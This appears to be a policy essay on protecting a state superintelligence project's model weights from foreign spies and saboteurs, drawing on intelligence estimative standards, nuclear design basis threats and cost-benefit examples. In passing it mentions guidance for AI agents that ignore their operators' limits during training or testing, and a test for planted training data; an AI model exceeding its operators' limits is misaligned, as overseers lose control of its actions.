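A clearance doesn't give access to every secret, because agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments and admit only officers whose jobs require it. This limits the damage a single spy can do, but it also means that an analyst who follows Chinese research on side channels may not know what their own agency has achieved, and the engineers who build side-channel tools may never see the reports on China.

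In December 1946 an American codebreaker in the Army's Venona programme read a Soviet telegram that listed scientists working on the Manhattan Project. The Army's codebreakers kept Venona from the CIA until about 1952, so the CIA analysts who expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 lacked this evidence of espionage. The telegram might not have changed their forecast much, because a list of names didn't show how much the spies had passed on. A compartment can hide alarming or reassuring facts, so a planner can't correct for it by always moving an estimate in one direction.

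Agencies also have much less experience running AI clusters than AI companies do. An expert in reading signals from a single cipher machine might overestimate the danger to a hall of 10,000 chips whose signals overlap. They might also underestimate the value of a small file of additional weights or a ten-minute conversation about training.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency wants access to "all" AI models and is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The NSA's deputy director didn't name the participating companies. Testing a model can help the NSA judge how much a rival would want it, but it reveals little about the building where the weights are stored.

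Officials and companies can also disagree about a system that both have studied. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow way round the models' safeguards. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames complicated law, obstacles to sharing information and a lack of standard procedures. She writes that the two sides had no "shared factual basis" and so made up the rules as they went along.

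### Who benefits from a high or low estimate

Intelligence agencies usually get more blame for missing an attack than for a false alarm, and a serious threat supports their requests for money and authority. Both incentives push their threat estimates up. In public, though, an agency may play down a method because it uses the method itself.

Security consultants have a more direct interest. After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer, Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* quoted Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments to companies: "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Mint gives no evidence for his figure, which would mean companies catch about one spy in seven. Former intelligence officers also have a financial reason to take the threat seriously, as most of the counterintelligence jobs in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* pay between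 $200,000 and $500,000.

AI laboratories have reasons both to overstate and to understate the threat. Protection costs money and slows research. Some OpenAI employees who warned their leaders about weak security concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. One person told the newspaper that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

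But a laboratory that wants government protection, or tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors, benefits from a high estimate of the threat. It can even present being a target as a reason to work there. An Anthropic job advertisement quoted by The Straits Times calls the company "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for states and advanced criminals.

None of these interests proves a claim wrong, but they make claims against the speaker's interest more informative. A company that admits its defences are weak, or an agency that says a threat is smaller than people fear, is usually making such a claim. Anthropic's admission that it can't stop sophisticated state attackers is a partial example, because the company softened it by adding that no competitor could either.

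### How intelligence analysts are supposed to express doubt

The rules for American intelligence analysts are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.) Analysts must distinguish likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that judgement is. They express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

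| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In an official report, the Harrises' phrase "almost certainly" would mean a probability of at least 95 percent. They call the theft of weights through side channels "plausible", which isn't in the directive's table, so a planner can't convert it into a number. The brothers don't have to follow the directive, but the comparison shows how much their wording leaves open. RAND's score of 3, which means 40 to 60 percent, extends from the directive's "unlikely" range into its "likely" range.

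Agencies have struggled with this problem for decades. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*. The percentages remove some of the ambiguity, but readers can't tell from them how firm the evidence is.

Suppose two analysts both say that an attack on a certain chip has a 30 percent chance of success. One has seen it succeed in 300 of 1,000 tests, the other in three of ten. Both then see five more tests succeed. The first analyst's success rate barely changes, from 30 to 30.3 percent, while the second's rises to 53 percent. A planner who knew the second analyst had low confidence would have paid for more tests before making a permanent decision.

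Readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely", so the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and point out significant disagreements between agencies. Where useful, they should say what new evidence would change their judgement. A cleared planner can therefore learn a great deal from a good assessment even if its conclusion is uncertain.

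### A warning without its grounds

An engineer without a clearance gets much less. For instance, the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026 and the calmer joint statement of the same day used the phrases "significant threat" and "immediate and widespread threat", neither of which is in the directive's table. Public security notices aren't intelligence assessments, but readers had no other account of the evidence.

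Government operators could still act. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told them to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't upgrade immediately. That advice was useful because replacement ciphers already existed. But a builder who heard only that side channels were a "significant threat" wouldn't know whether to buy thicker shielding, request different chips or search more often for hidden sensors.

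A planner who isn't told what warnings are based on also can't tell whether two of them come from the same source. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent probability that a rival has a certain method, then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the rival has it as if it doesn't. Her estimate should rise to 50 percent. Later a former official gives her the same warning. If she treats it as independent and equally strong evidence, she will raise her estimate to 80 percent. But if the official is relying only on the original report, her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

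Agencies can publish more when the evidence is less sensitive. For example, NSA, CISA and FBI marked their advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), for unrestricted sharing. It describes networks of proxies, known as "transfer stations", and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies also wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent on the directive's scale, and claiming that the government knew about the copying is much weaker than claiming that it directed the copying.

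### Former officers inside AI companies

A person or group that joined the two kinds of knowledge would need current secret intelligence, detailed knowledge of the project's machines and staff, and permission to share their conclusions with planners. Someone independent should also be able to check the work.

AI companies have tried to join some of this knowledge by hiring people from intelligence and law enforcement. Besides OpenAI's recruits from the CIA, Constantin mentions Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director. Anthropic has recruited intelligence officers for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own employees. The national security council that advises Anthropic includes David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director, and Dave Luber, who led the NSA's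 cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times.

Former government officials can recognise an approach by a foreign spy or a badly designed access rule, and those inside the company can examine real systems. But they may not share the secrets they learned in government, and those secrets go out of date after they leave. Some keep a clearance, which can get them into a briefing but doesn't let them repeat what they hear to an uncleared colleague. The company decides what they may inspect and whether to follow their advice, and outsiders can't easily check either decision. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now works for a risk consultancy, told The Straits Times that companies were becoming more aware of the danger but "still have a long way to go".

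### The NSA's centre and the missing playbook

The NSA has had an AI security unit, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, since 2023. Lawfare notes that Congress wrote the center into law in the defence act for 2025. Congress placed it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and told it to develop guidance on defending AI systems against attacks. It has been called the Super Intelligence Security Center since the president's order on terminology.

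The centre has access to the NSA's intelligence, but its recent public work mostly concerns other problems. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) describes its advice on a protocol that connects AI models to other software. In October, the centre helped write ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that ignore their operators' limits during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Neither document would help a builder decide how to keep a foreign intelligence service from reading data from a chip. The NSA's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress can check the centre's secret work, but the public sees little of what they find.

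The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress, would have given the centre a more ambitious task. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Senate version. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", visit AI facilities, interview specialists and work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect models from states. RAND, which runs several such centres, would have fitted that description.

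Congress enacted a looser provision on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025):

| Subject | Proposed playbook | Enacted provision |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | First report after 90 days, final report after 270 | None |
| Work with developers | Interviews, expert panels and visits to AI facilities | The NSA may collaborate, on a voluntary basis |
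| Government's role | Identify the security levels that need substantial state involvement, and describe a hypothetical government-run project | Not mentioned |
| Threats | Theft, with side channels named explicitly | Theft and sabotage, with a focus on cybersecurity; side channels not named |
| Publication | A public version, and possibly a classified annex | Guidance at classified or unclassified levels |

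The enacted provision improves on the bill in one respect by covering sabotage and the supply chain. But it drops the parts that would have brought intelligence officers into AI facilities and made them publish a version for outsiders. If Congress had passed the bill on that December day, the NSA's final report would have been due by 14 September 2026. The agency doesn't appear to have released the weaker guidance publicly by early December, although it could comply by sharing a classified version with selected companies.

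### Why the agencies can't simply watch a laboratory

The NSA is allowed to spy on a Chinese hacking unit abroad, but American law restricts what it can do on the network of a company in the United States that the unit attacks. The main restrictions came after congressional inquiries in the 1970s revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. To target a company there, the government must normally show probable cause that the company is a foreign power or an agent of one.

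Executive Order 12333, from 1981, treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons", so agencies may collect, keep and share information about them only under procedures approved by the attorney general. The order also generally bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country. The FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies at home, but it usually needs a court order or consent to read private communications.

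Foreign hackers can exploit this division. Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told a Senate committee in 2021 that such hackers were using computers inside the United States because his agency couldn't watch them there. So the company may be the only one able to see an attack, even when the NSA knows the attacker well.

A laboratory can give officials access to its own systems and make monitoring a condition of employment. That wouldn't cover its employees' private phones or its suppliers' networks. Consent also depends on trust, which is one reason Hersman worries that the dispute over Mythos has damaged relations. These limits matter most if private companies do the research. If the state ran a superintelligence project on its own sites, it would have much wider powers to inspect equipment and vet staff there.

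### Briefings and a fusion centre

Cleared briefings give companies current intelligence without letting agencies into their networks. An officer can tell a laboratory's security chief about a method a foreign service is using. But the officer's agency chooses what to reveal, and the security chief usually can't get a second opinion.

The chief then has to use the information without repeating it to uncleared engineers. She can order them to move a row of servers, but they can't suggest a cheaper solution without knowing the reason for the move. Clearing more engineers would help, but a clearance generally requires American citizenship, which rules out some of the people who know the machines best. Mint notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China.

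If agencies gave the laboratories the classified threat assessments that Brianna Rosen requested in Gupta's report, they could include a tearline, an old device in intelligence reporting. The writer puts a less secret version of the report below a line so that more people can read it. The text below the line might give how strong a shield must be but leave out how anyone learned that it was necessary.

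Hersman wants a permanent fusion centre, where the government and AI companies would combine information about threats. She points to similar ideas from three research organisations, including a proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. Regular contact would let a chip engineer challenge an intelligence officer's assumptions before they become requirements. But Hersman is mainly concerned with people who misuse AI to build weapons or hack. A centre with that mission might know little about the cables and walls of a particular site unless somebody added them to its task.

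### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, is Director of National Intelligence and so can see more secret intelligence than any company adviser. The president's science advisers, under David Sacks, will draw on experts including Nobel laureates for their risk study, according to Asianet Newsable. The Force's committees will deal with reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability.

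None of these has the stated task of estimating what foreign services could do to a superintelligence project. The committee on reporting and response could bring in information about attacks, and the science advisers could include engineers who understand AI clusters. It isn't public whether they will see secret intelligence about side channels. The Force also depends on companies for facts about their buildings and networks. Since it answers to the White House, an outside check would have to come from Congress or from experts the White House allows to read the evidence.

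### A precedent from the encryption debate

Experts outside the agencies have done something similar before. In the 1990s, American officials wanted to limit strong encryption and often said critics would understand if they could see the secret evidence. Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies, for an independent study. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members obtained clearances and received classified briefings.

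*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that the secret details weren't central to the policy arguments, and that people could reasonably hold the debate in public. Readers didn't have to see any secrets or take an agency's word for this, because the committee's cleared members had examined the secret details for them. The three uncleared members could check that the published argument made sense without the briefings.

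The strength of foreign side-channel attacks is a harder subject for such a committee because the details matter. An engineer can't work out how thick a shield should be from a general argument about policy. The members would also need to know AI hardware well and to inspect a working cluster. But they could publish whether the secret evidence had raised, lowered or barely changed their estimate, which would help a planner even without the reasons. The agencies might object even to that, because a rival that had a strong side-channel attack would learn from a reassuring answer that the United States hadn't noticed it.

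## How to set a threat model while the estimates disagree

A cleared committee could take years to report, and a superintelligence project would have to order its buildings and chips long before then. Its planners can choose defences without settling the dispute. They could pick a class of attacker to resist, work from a fixed, detailed description of one attacker, rely on physical limits that bind every attacker, or buy now only what they can't add later. Most projects would need some combination, because each method requires different knowledge and fails in a different way.

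| Procedure | What planners must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attacker class | How highly rivals will rank the project | People who agree on the class still imagine different methods |
| Fix a design basis threat | Attackers' numbers, tools and tactics, in enough detail to test against | Cost shapes the description, or it goes out of date |
| Design to physical limits | What the attacker has to take, and every way out | The attacker uses a route the limit doesn't cover |
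| Buy early only what the project can't add later | Which features can't wait, and how much warning to expect | The warning never comes |

### Choosing an attacker class

RAND's scale of operational capacity is one way to choose. Another is the six-tier scale in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. It sorts attackers mainly by how they get the flaws they exploit. Attackers in the lowest two tiers exploit flaws that are already public, and those in the middle two find new ones. States in the top two can create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product while its maker is designing or shipping it. In the sixth tier, states combine hacking with the rest of their military and intelligence power.

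An engineer may find the Board's tiers easier to use than OC5, because the Board's phrase "creates flaws in the supply chain" suggests what to inspect, while OC5's "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art" doesn't. But the tiers don't indicate how much effort a state would devote to one target.

Both scales leave the choice of attacker to the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes the protection a site would probably need against an attacker the reader has already picked. A project can also choose different attackers for different parts of its work. The Board doubted that the Pentagon could protect everything against the top tiers, and recommended concentrating on nuclear forces and a limited set of conventional ones. An AI project could likewise plan against OC5 where it keeps the weights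 and against a weaker class of attacker in its ordinary offices.

### How the United States fixes a nuclear design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker a site must be able to defend against. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets one for the sites that build and store American nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets one for commercial nuclear power plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

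GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) explains DOE's procedure. The Defense Intelligence Agency first leads the security offices of several other agencies in writing an intelligence assessment called the Postulated Threat. DOE then turns the assessment into a classified requirement that covers the size and abilities of a terrorist force, along with spies, criminals, disgruntled employees and insiders who help an attacker. A companion document lists weapons and tactics.

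The contractors that run the sites must supply enough guards and equipment to meet the requirement. They test their defences with computer models and mock attacks, and each site's security plan records how much risk DOE and the contractor have agreed to accept. An AI project would benefit from keeping a similar record, because somebody would then have to sign for the remaining risk.

#### The "funding basis threat"

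DOE officials realised immediately after the 2001 attacks that their 1999 requirement was obsolete, but they took 21 months to replace it. The intelligence assessment came out nine months late, partly because the agencies argued about how large future attacks might be and what it would cost to defend against them. Meanwhile, the sites officially had to defend only against the threat defined in 1999.

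Under the May 2003 requirement, sites had to prepare for more attackers than under the old one, but in most cases for fewer than the intelligence assessment estimated. Only sites that handled complete weapons had to prepare for a force near the lower end of the assessment's range. Other sites with weapons-grade material prepared for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s. Some DOE officials called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

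DOE's Office of Security defended the lower numbers. It was planning five years ahead, while the assessment looked ahead ten, and it thought terrorists would find it harder to operate in the United States than abroad. These are reasonable arguments, although GAO noted that the 2003 assessment had dropped the distinction between home and abroad that its 1998 predecessor made. DOE's own oversight office also objected, because attackers at some sites might have been able to assemble a crude nuclear device from the material they found. It wanted those sites to have the same protection as weapons sites, since an attack on either could end in a nuclear explosion.

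DOE issued four versions of the requirement in a little over five years, although some sites had estimated that they needed up to five years to meet a single one. According to GAO, DOE adopted a larger threat in October 2004, which sites had to meet by October 2008. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigned for stronger protection, gives rough numbers in *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex for Transition to Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The 2003 version assumed fewer than half as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of 2001, and the 2004 version assumed close to 19. In November 2005 DOE decided that the 2004 version would cost too much and replaced it with a weaker one. GAO found that most sites stopped working on the 2005 version when DOE issued another policy in 2008.

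Cost has to influence what a site defends against, but DOE let it alter the description of the attacker, so a reader couldn't tell whether officials expected few terrorists or couldn't afford to stop more. An AI project could leave the intelligence estimate unchanged and record separately which parts of it the defences don't cover, and why.

#### Industry's objections at the power plants

NRC staff receive intelligence from other agencies and screen it for methods terrorists might use against an American power plant. They ask, for example, whether a group has used a weapon in a stable country, how often it has done so, and how well guarded the targets were. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found the procedure generally logical and well defined.

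In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry. The industry's trade association objected to several weapons. Defending against one of them would have cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The association also wanted the draft to assume a smaller vehicle bomb. The staff removed some of the weapons and reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed. The five-member commission then removed two more weapons, although the staff had strong intelligence for including them.

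NRC officials said the staff had changed their minds after further analysis, and GAO didn't prove otherwise. But because the same people had assessed the threat and heard the industry's complaints, outsiders had reason to suspect that the industry had influenced them. GAO recommended that another office handle the industry's comments. It also asked the commission for explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably resist, essentially to limit the commissioners' discretion. NRC officials objected to detailed criteria for that same reason.

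One commissioner had suggested keeping the larger bomb and exempting plants that didn't have enough land to place barriers far enough away. Everyone with access would then have known which plants fell short. The same approach would suit a city laboratory that can't put enough distance between its servers and the street.

### Where a private company's duty ends

Under a 1967 US rule, 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to protect the plant against attacks, including sabotage, "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967)). The reasoning is that national defence is the government's job. NRC officials told GAO that the rule was a response to fears that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida.

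If the government copied this rule word for word, a laboratory in a superintelligence project could ignore the attackers who matter most. Anthropic already similarly excludes the most capable governments from the threats its current protection covers.

The NRC later read its exemption more narrowly. According to GAO, the NRC explained in a 2007 revision that the 1967 rule concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, and it added cyberattacks to the design basis threat. On this reading, the method of attack matters more than the attacker's nationality. A laboratory would have to resist phishing by Russian intelligence, because criminals use phishing too, while the government would deal with missiles.

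Many of the disputed threats fall between these cases. An army has no special skill at spending ten years recruiting a researcher, altering chips on their way from the factory or reading signals from a server, and few criminals could do any of these well. A company can build shielding and inspect deliveries, but it may not know how thick the shielding must be or which supplier a foreign intelligence service has compromised.

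The weapons sites offer a better model than the power plants for this middle ground. Their contractors work for the government, which defines the threat they must defend against and includes spies in it. A laboratory inside a public project would be in a similar position. The state could decide which foreign methods the site must resist and pay for whatever goes beyond ordinary commercial security, while the company would build and run the defences. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also expects that companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the highest levels of security.

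Some tasks would have to stay with the state. The NRC requires nuclear power plants only to stop attackers from disabling vital equipment. It doesn't require them to "defeat" attackers, because that could involve offensive tactics that private guards can't legally use. A laboratory likewise can't lawfully break into a foreign hacking unit's computers, though a government agency might be able to.

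Dividing responsibility this way can leave gaps. DOE relied on other agencies to stop an aircraft attack, but GAO noted that some sites were so close to airports or flight routes that military jets might have little time to respond. DOE officials also expected a ground attack to be over before outside help arrived. A contract with a laboratory should specify who handles each kind of attack and how long the site must hold out alone.

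### Physical limits and early purchases

Some defences work equally well against attackers of any skill level. A hardware cap on outgoing data is one, because hacking skill can't raise the cap. Planners who rely on such limits don't have to estimate how skilled attackers secretly are, but they must know what data an attacker needs and every route by which that data could leave.

The NRC's staff partly reasoned this way about attacks by boat. They chose a bomb large enough to seriously damage a plant's water intake and judged that a bigger one would add little, so they didn't have to work out the largest bomb that terrorists could put on a boat. Planners at an AI project could similarly assume that any one employee works for a rival, and make sure that no single person can copy the weights, without estimating whom the rival might recruit. This approach doesn't cover two employees working together,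 or a researcher who describes a training method from memory.

Buying protection early also avoids the dispute over how likely an attack is. NRC did not include an attack from the air in the design basis threat for power plants that GAO reviewed. But its 2009 rule, *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors*, required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner and include practical features that keep the core cooled with less reliance on operators' actions. NRC could require this without deciding how likely such an attack was, because changing a reactor's design costs much less than changing a reactor that has already been built.

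Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to AI. They want laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips are prepared in advance. But six months is far too long if a laboratory learns of the threat only when the theft happens.

A project could use its own progress as the trigger instead of a warning about the enemy. Thiergart and colleagues say the primary use for SL5 is a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research. A project can measure how much of its research its models do, but it may never learn what a foreign service can do. It could begin the six-month switch when its models do an agreed share of the research, and train the next, more valuable model only after the switch is complete.

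### When it pays to settle the dispute

A calculation with invented figures shows which decisions the disagreement affects. Suppose two equally credible groups estimate the chance that a rival steals a project's weights, one at 2 percent and the other at 30 percent. The theft would cost $100 billion, and a proposed measure would remove 80 percent of the risk.

The average estimate is 16 percent, so the expected loss is $16 billion. The measure removes 80 percent of that, which makes it worth $12.8 billion on average. It is worth $1.6 billion (0.8 × 0.02 × $100 billion) if the low estimate is right and $24 billion if the high estimate is right.

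Suppose the measure costs $2 billion. Building it is the right choice on the average estimate, with an expected gain of $10.8 billion. If the planner could learn beforehand which group is correct, half the time she would learn that the high estimate is right, build, and gain $22 billion. The other half she would learn that the low estimate is right and not build, for a gain of zero. Her average gain would be $11 billion, so knowing the answer is worth only $0.2 billion.

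If building costs $10 billion, it is still the right choice on the average estimate, but the expected gain is only $2.8 billion. If she knew the answer before deciding, she would gain $14 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $7 billion. Knowing the answer is therefore worth $4.2 billion, 21 times as much as before.

| Cost of the measure | Expected gain without knowing who is right | Expected gain if the planner knows | Value of knowing |
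|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $10.8 billion | $11 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.8 billion | $7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $12.8 billion | Nothing | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $20 billion | Nothing (she doesn't build) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $25 billion | Nothing (she doesn't build) | Nothing | Nothing |

The dispute matters most for the most expensive measures a planner would seriously consider. Both groups would pay $1 billion for this measure, and neither would pay $25 billion. A project can therefore adopt bag searches, better vetting and limits on access before the dispute is settled. Before it redesigns its chips or moves its main site, it should be willing to spend a lot on better evidence, such as side-channel tests on a working cluster or a review by cleared engineers.

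The same example shows why buying part of a measure early can be attractive. Suppose the $10 billion measure consists of $1 billion of foundations and extra space, which the project must buy now, and $9 billion of shielding, which can wait until the project learns which estimate is right. If the high estimate is right, the project finishes the work and gains $14 billion. If the low estimate is right, it stops and loses $1 billion. The average gain is $6.5 billion, compared with $2.8 billion for building everything immediately. This works only if the project gets a reliable answer before the attack.

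#### What the example leaves out

No source of evidence is perfect, and a report that is sometimes wrong is worth less than the table suggests. There are also more than two possible answers. The 80 percent figure is as uncertain as the threat, because a method that makes theft more likely may also defeat the protection. A rival blocked on one route may use another, so two measures that each remove 80 percent of the risk on their own could together remove much less than 96 percent.

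The size of the loss is probably the least reliable figure. If a theft would cost $1 trillion, the measure is worth $16 billion even on the low estimate. Both groups should then support spending $10 billion on it, even though they disagree about the threat. Planners should therefore check whether they agree on what the weights are worth before arguing about foreign side channels.

Some officials prefer to leave out probability. After an audit of cybersecurity at American nuclear weapons sites, a GAO speaker said that an attack's consequences could be so serious that planners are safest treating its likelihood "as if it's 100 percent", according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats*. This is a good reason to prepare for an attack whose likelihood nobody can estimate, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Treating the attack as certain would make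 the measure in the example worth $80 billion, over three times its value on the high estimate. It would also give an unlikely attack the same priority as a probable one.

### Sabotage as a state's strategy

Calculations about stolen weights leave out attackers who want the project to fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that sabotage is the natural response to a superintelligence project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang led the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

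"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival has cause for alarm whether the project succeeds or fails, because a state that controls its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Rivals may therefore threaten to disrupt the project, through anything from covert operations that degrade training to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists because sabotage is relatively easy. The Harrises' low estimate of the cost of disabling a data centre supports that premise.

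The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a rival has to act before the superintelligence project succeeds, using whatever it can learn about research inside another country's computers. It could strike too late, or strike a project that was years from success. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

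Even if a planner doubts that mutual threats would keep the peace, the possibility that one capable state might find sabotage attractive changes several parts of the threat model. The project should expect to be a high-priority target even for rivals that don't want its weights. It also needs spare parts, a second site and ways to detect tampering with training data, none of which a cap on outgoing data provides. The attacker may not mind being discovered, since a threat deters better when the victim knows who is behind it.

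Defences can also affect which attack a rival chooses. If a project blocks every covert form of sabotage, a frightened rival may have to choose between accepting defeat and launching missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate their escalation steps clearly, build AI infrastructure far from cities and allow some transparency into data centres. Transparency conflicts with the secrecy that protects against theft. A government might offer to reveal a site's power use or number of chips while hiding its software. The people who design the security can't make that offer, but they should at least tell political leaders which attacks their defences would make more likely.

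### The cost of slower research

Security measures can delay research as well as cost money. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and once worked on Anthropic's security team. He stressed that this estimate was rough, and cited a RAND suggestion that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years. He thought the government had to be involved because a company that paid for all this alone would fall behind competitors that didn't.

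In a race, even good security can shorten a project's expected lead, because it slows research. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project needs 24 months at full speed and its rival will take 33, so the project has a nine-month lead. Strict isolation slows research to 80 percent of full speed, so the project needs 30 months and its lead shrinks to three. Assume that a theft would wipe out the lead and that isolation removes 80 percent of the risk of theft. Isolation gives a longer expected lead only if the chance of theft without it is above about 71 percent. If isolation slows research by only 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 35 percent.

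This calculation covers only who finishes first. It leaves out the danger that a thief would use the model recklessly, which could justify isolation at much lower odds. It also counts slower research purely as a loss, though people who think the race itself is dangerous might welcome some delay.

Delay also affects how much the dispute over the threat matters. If an isolated network costs $2 billion to build and delays research at a cost of $8 billion, its total cost is $10 billion. In the earlier example, that raises the value of knowing who is right from $0.2 billion to $4.2 billion. Planners can avoid some of this cost by applying the strictest rules only to the few people who need the full weights, as Sella Nevo recommends. Spending on making secure systems pleasant to use may improve security as much as stronger barriers would, because researchers are less likely to resist the rules.

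### A target that someone can test

RAND says that an SL5 system could "plausibly" thwart most top-priority operations. A builder can aim for that standard, but an inspector could not show that a site had failed to meet it. A testable target specifies the attacker, the attacker's goal, the period and the acceptable chance that the attack succeeds. For example, a project might require that a top-priority operation by the most capable state have at most a 10 percent chance of obtaining a usable copy of the weights over two years of normal work.

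Small changes in the wording matter. The target should cover all operations in the period combined, because repeated attempts raise the attacker's overall chance of success. "Normal work" matters too, since a vault that nobody opens is easy to protect. Other goals need their own targets, as in these illustrations:

| Attacker's goal | Possible target | A test of part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | At most a 10 percent chance over two years, for all operations together | Give testers one employee's access and see whether they can get marked dummy files out |
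| Stop the work | Training resumes within 30 days of losing any one component | Disconnect the component and rehearse the replacement |
| Corrupt a model | Staff detect planted training data before the model goes into use | Insert harmless false data without telling the staff |

Nobody can test the first target directly. To be 95 percent confident that an attack's chance of success is below 10 percent, a project would need 29 independent attempts to fail in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent. It can't stage 29 operations with 1,000 people and $1 billion each. Ten failures in a row would only rule out a chance above about 26 percent with the same confidence.

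Testers can break the operation into stages instead. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of recruiting an employee, the employee then has a 40 percent chance of reaching the weights, and the attacker then has a 50 percent chance of getting them out. The whole operation has a 10 percent chance of success. But testers must begin each stage with everything the attacker would have gained by then. If the recruited employee can also switch off the alarm on outgoing data, the chance of getting the weights out might be 90 percent, which would raise the total to 18 percent. The estimate for recruitment will remain partly a guess, because a company can't ethically or safely find out how many of its staff would betray it.

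In the mock attacks at nuclear power plants, the attackers could use only the weapons and number of people in the design basis threat, so a plant could pass without being ready for anything worse. NRC later let plants that clearly won their first two exercises choose to face a stronger attack. In one inspection that GAO observed, a leak about the planned scenario may have helped the guards. People testing the AI project's security should be free to depart from the official threat model and shouldn't share their plans with the people they are testing.

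An intelligence agency could also test a chip or a shielded room by attacking it with secret methods, then tell the project only whether the defence had held. The project would learn more from that than from a warning, although its engineers would still have to guess why a defence had failed. Somebody must also have the power to act on a failure. RAND studied how to make AI developers meet security standards, drawing on nuclear, chemical and health-care rules, and concluded that requirements need verification and enforcement.

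### When to revise the threat model

The NRC reviews the terrorist threat twice a year, but between the late 1970s and 2003 it revised the power plants' design basis threat only twice, after vehicle incidents in 1993, including the first bombing of the World Trade Center, and after the September 11 attacks. A superintelligence project can't wait for an attack before revising its threat model, because it might not notice a theft and couldn't take the weights back.

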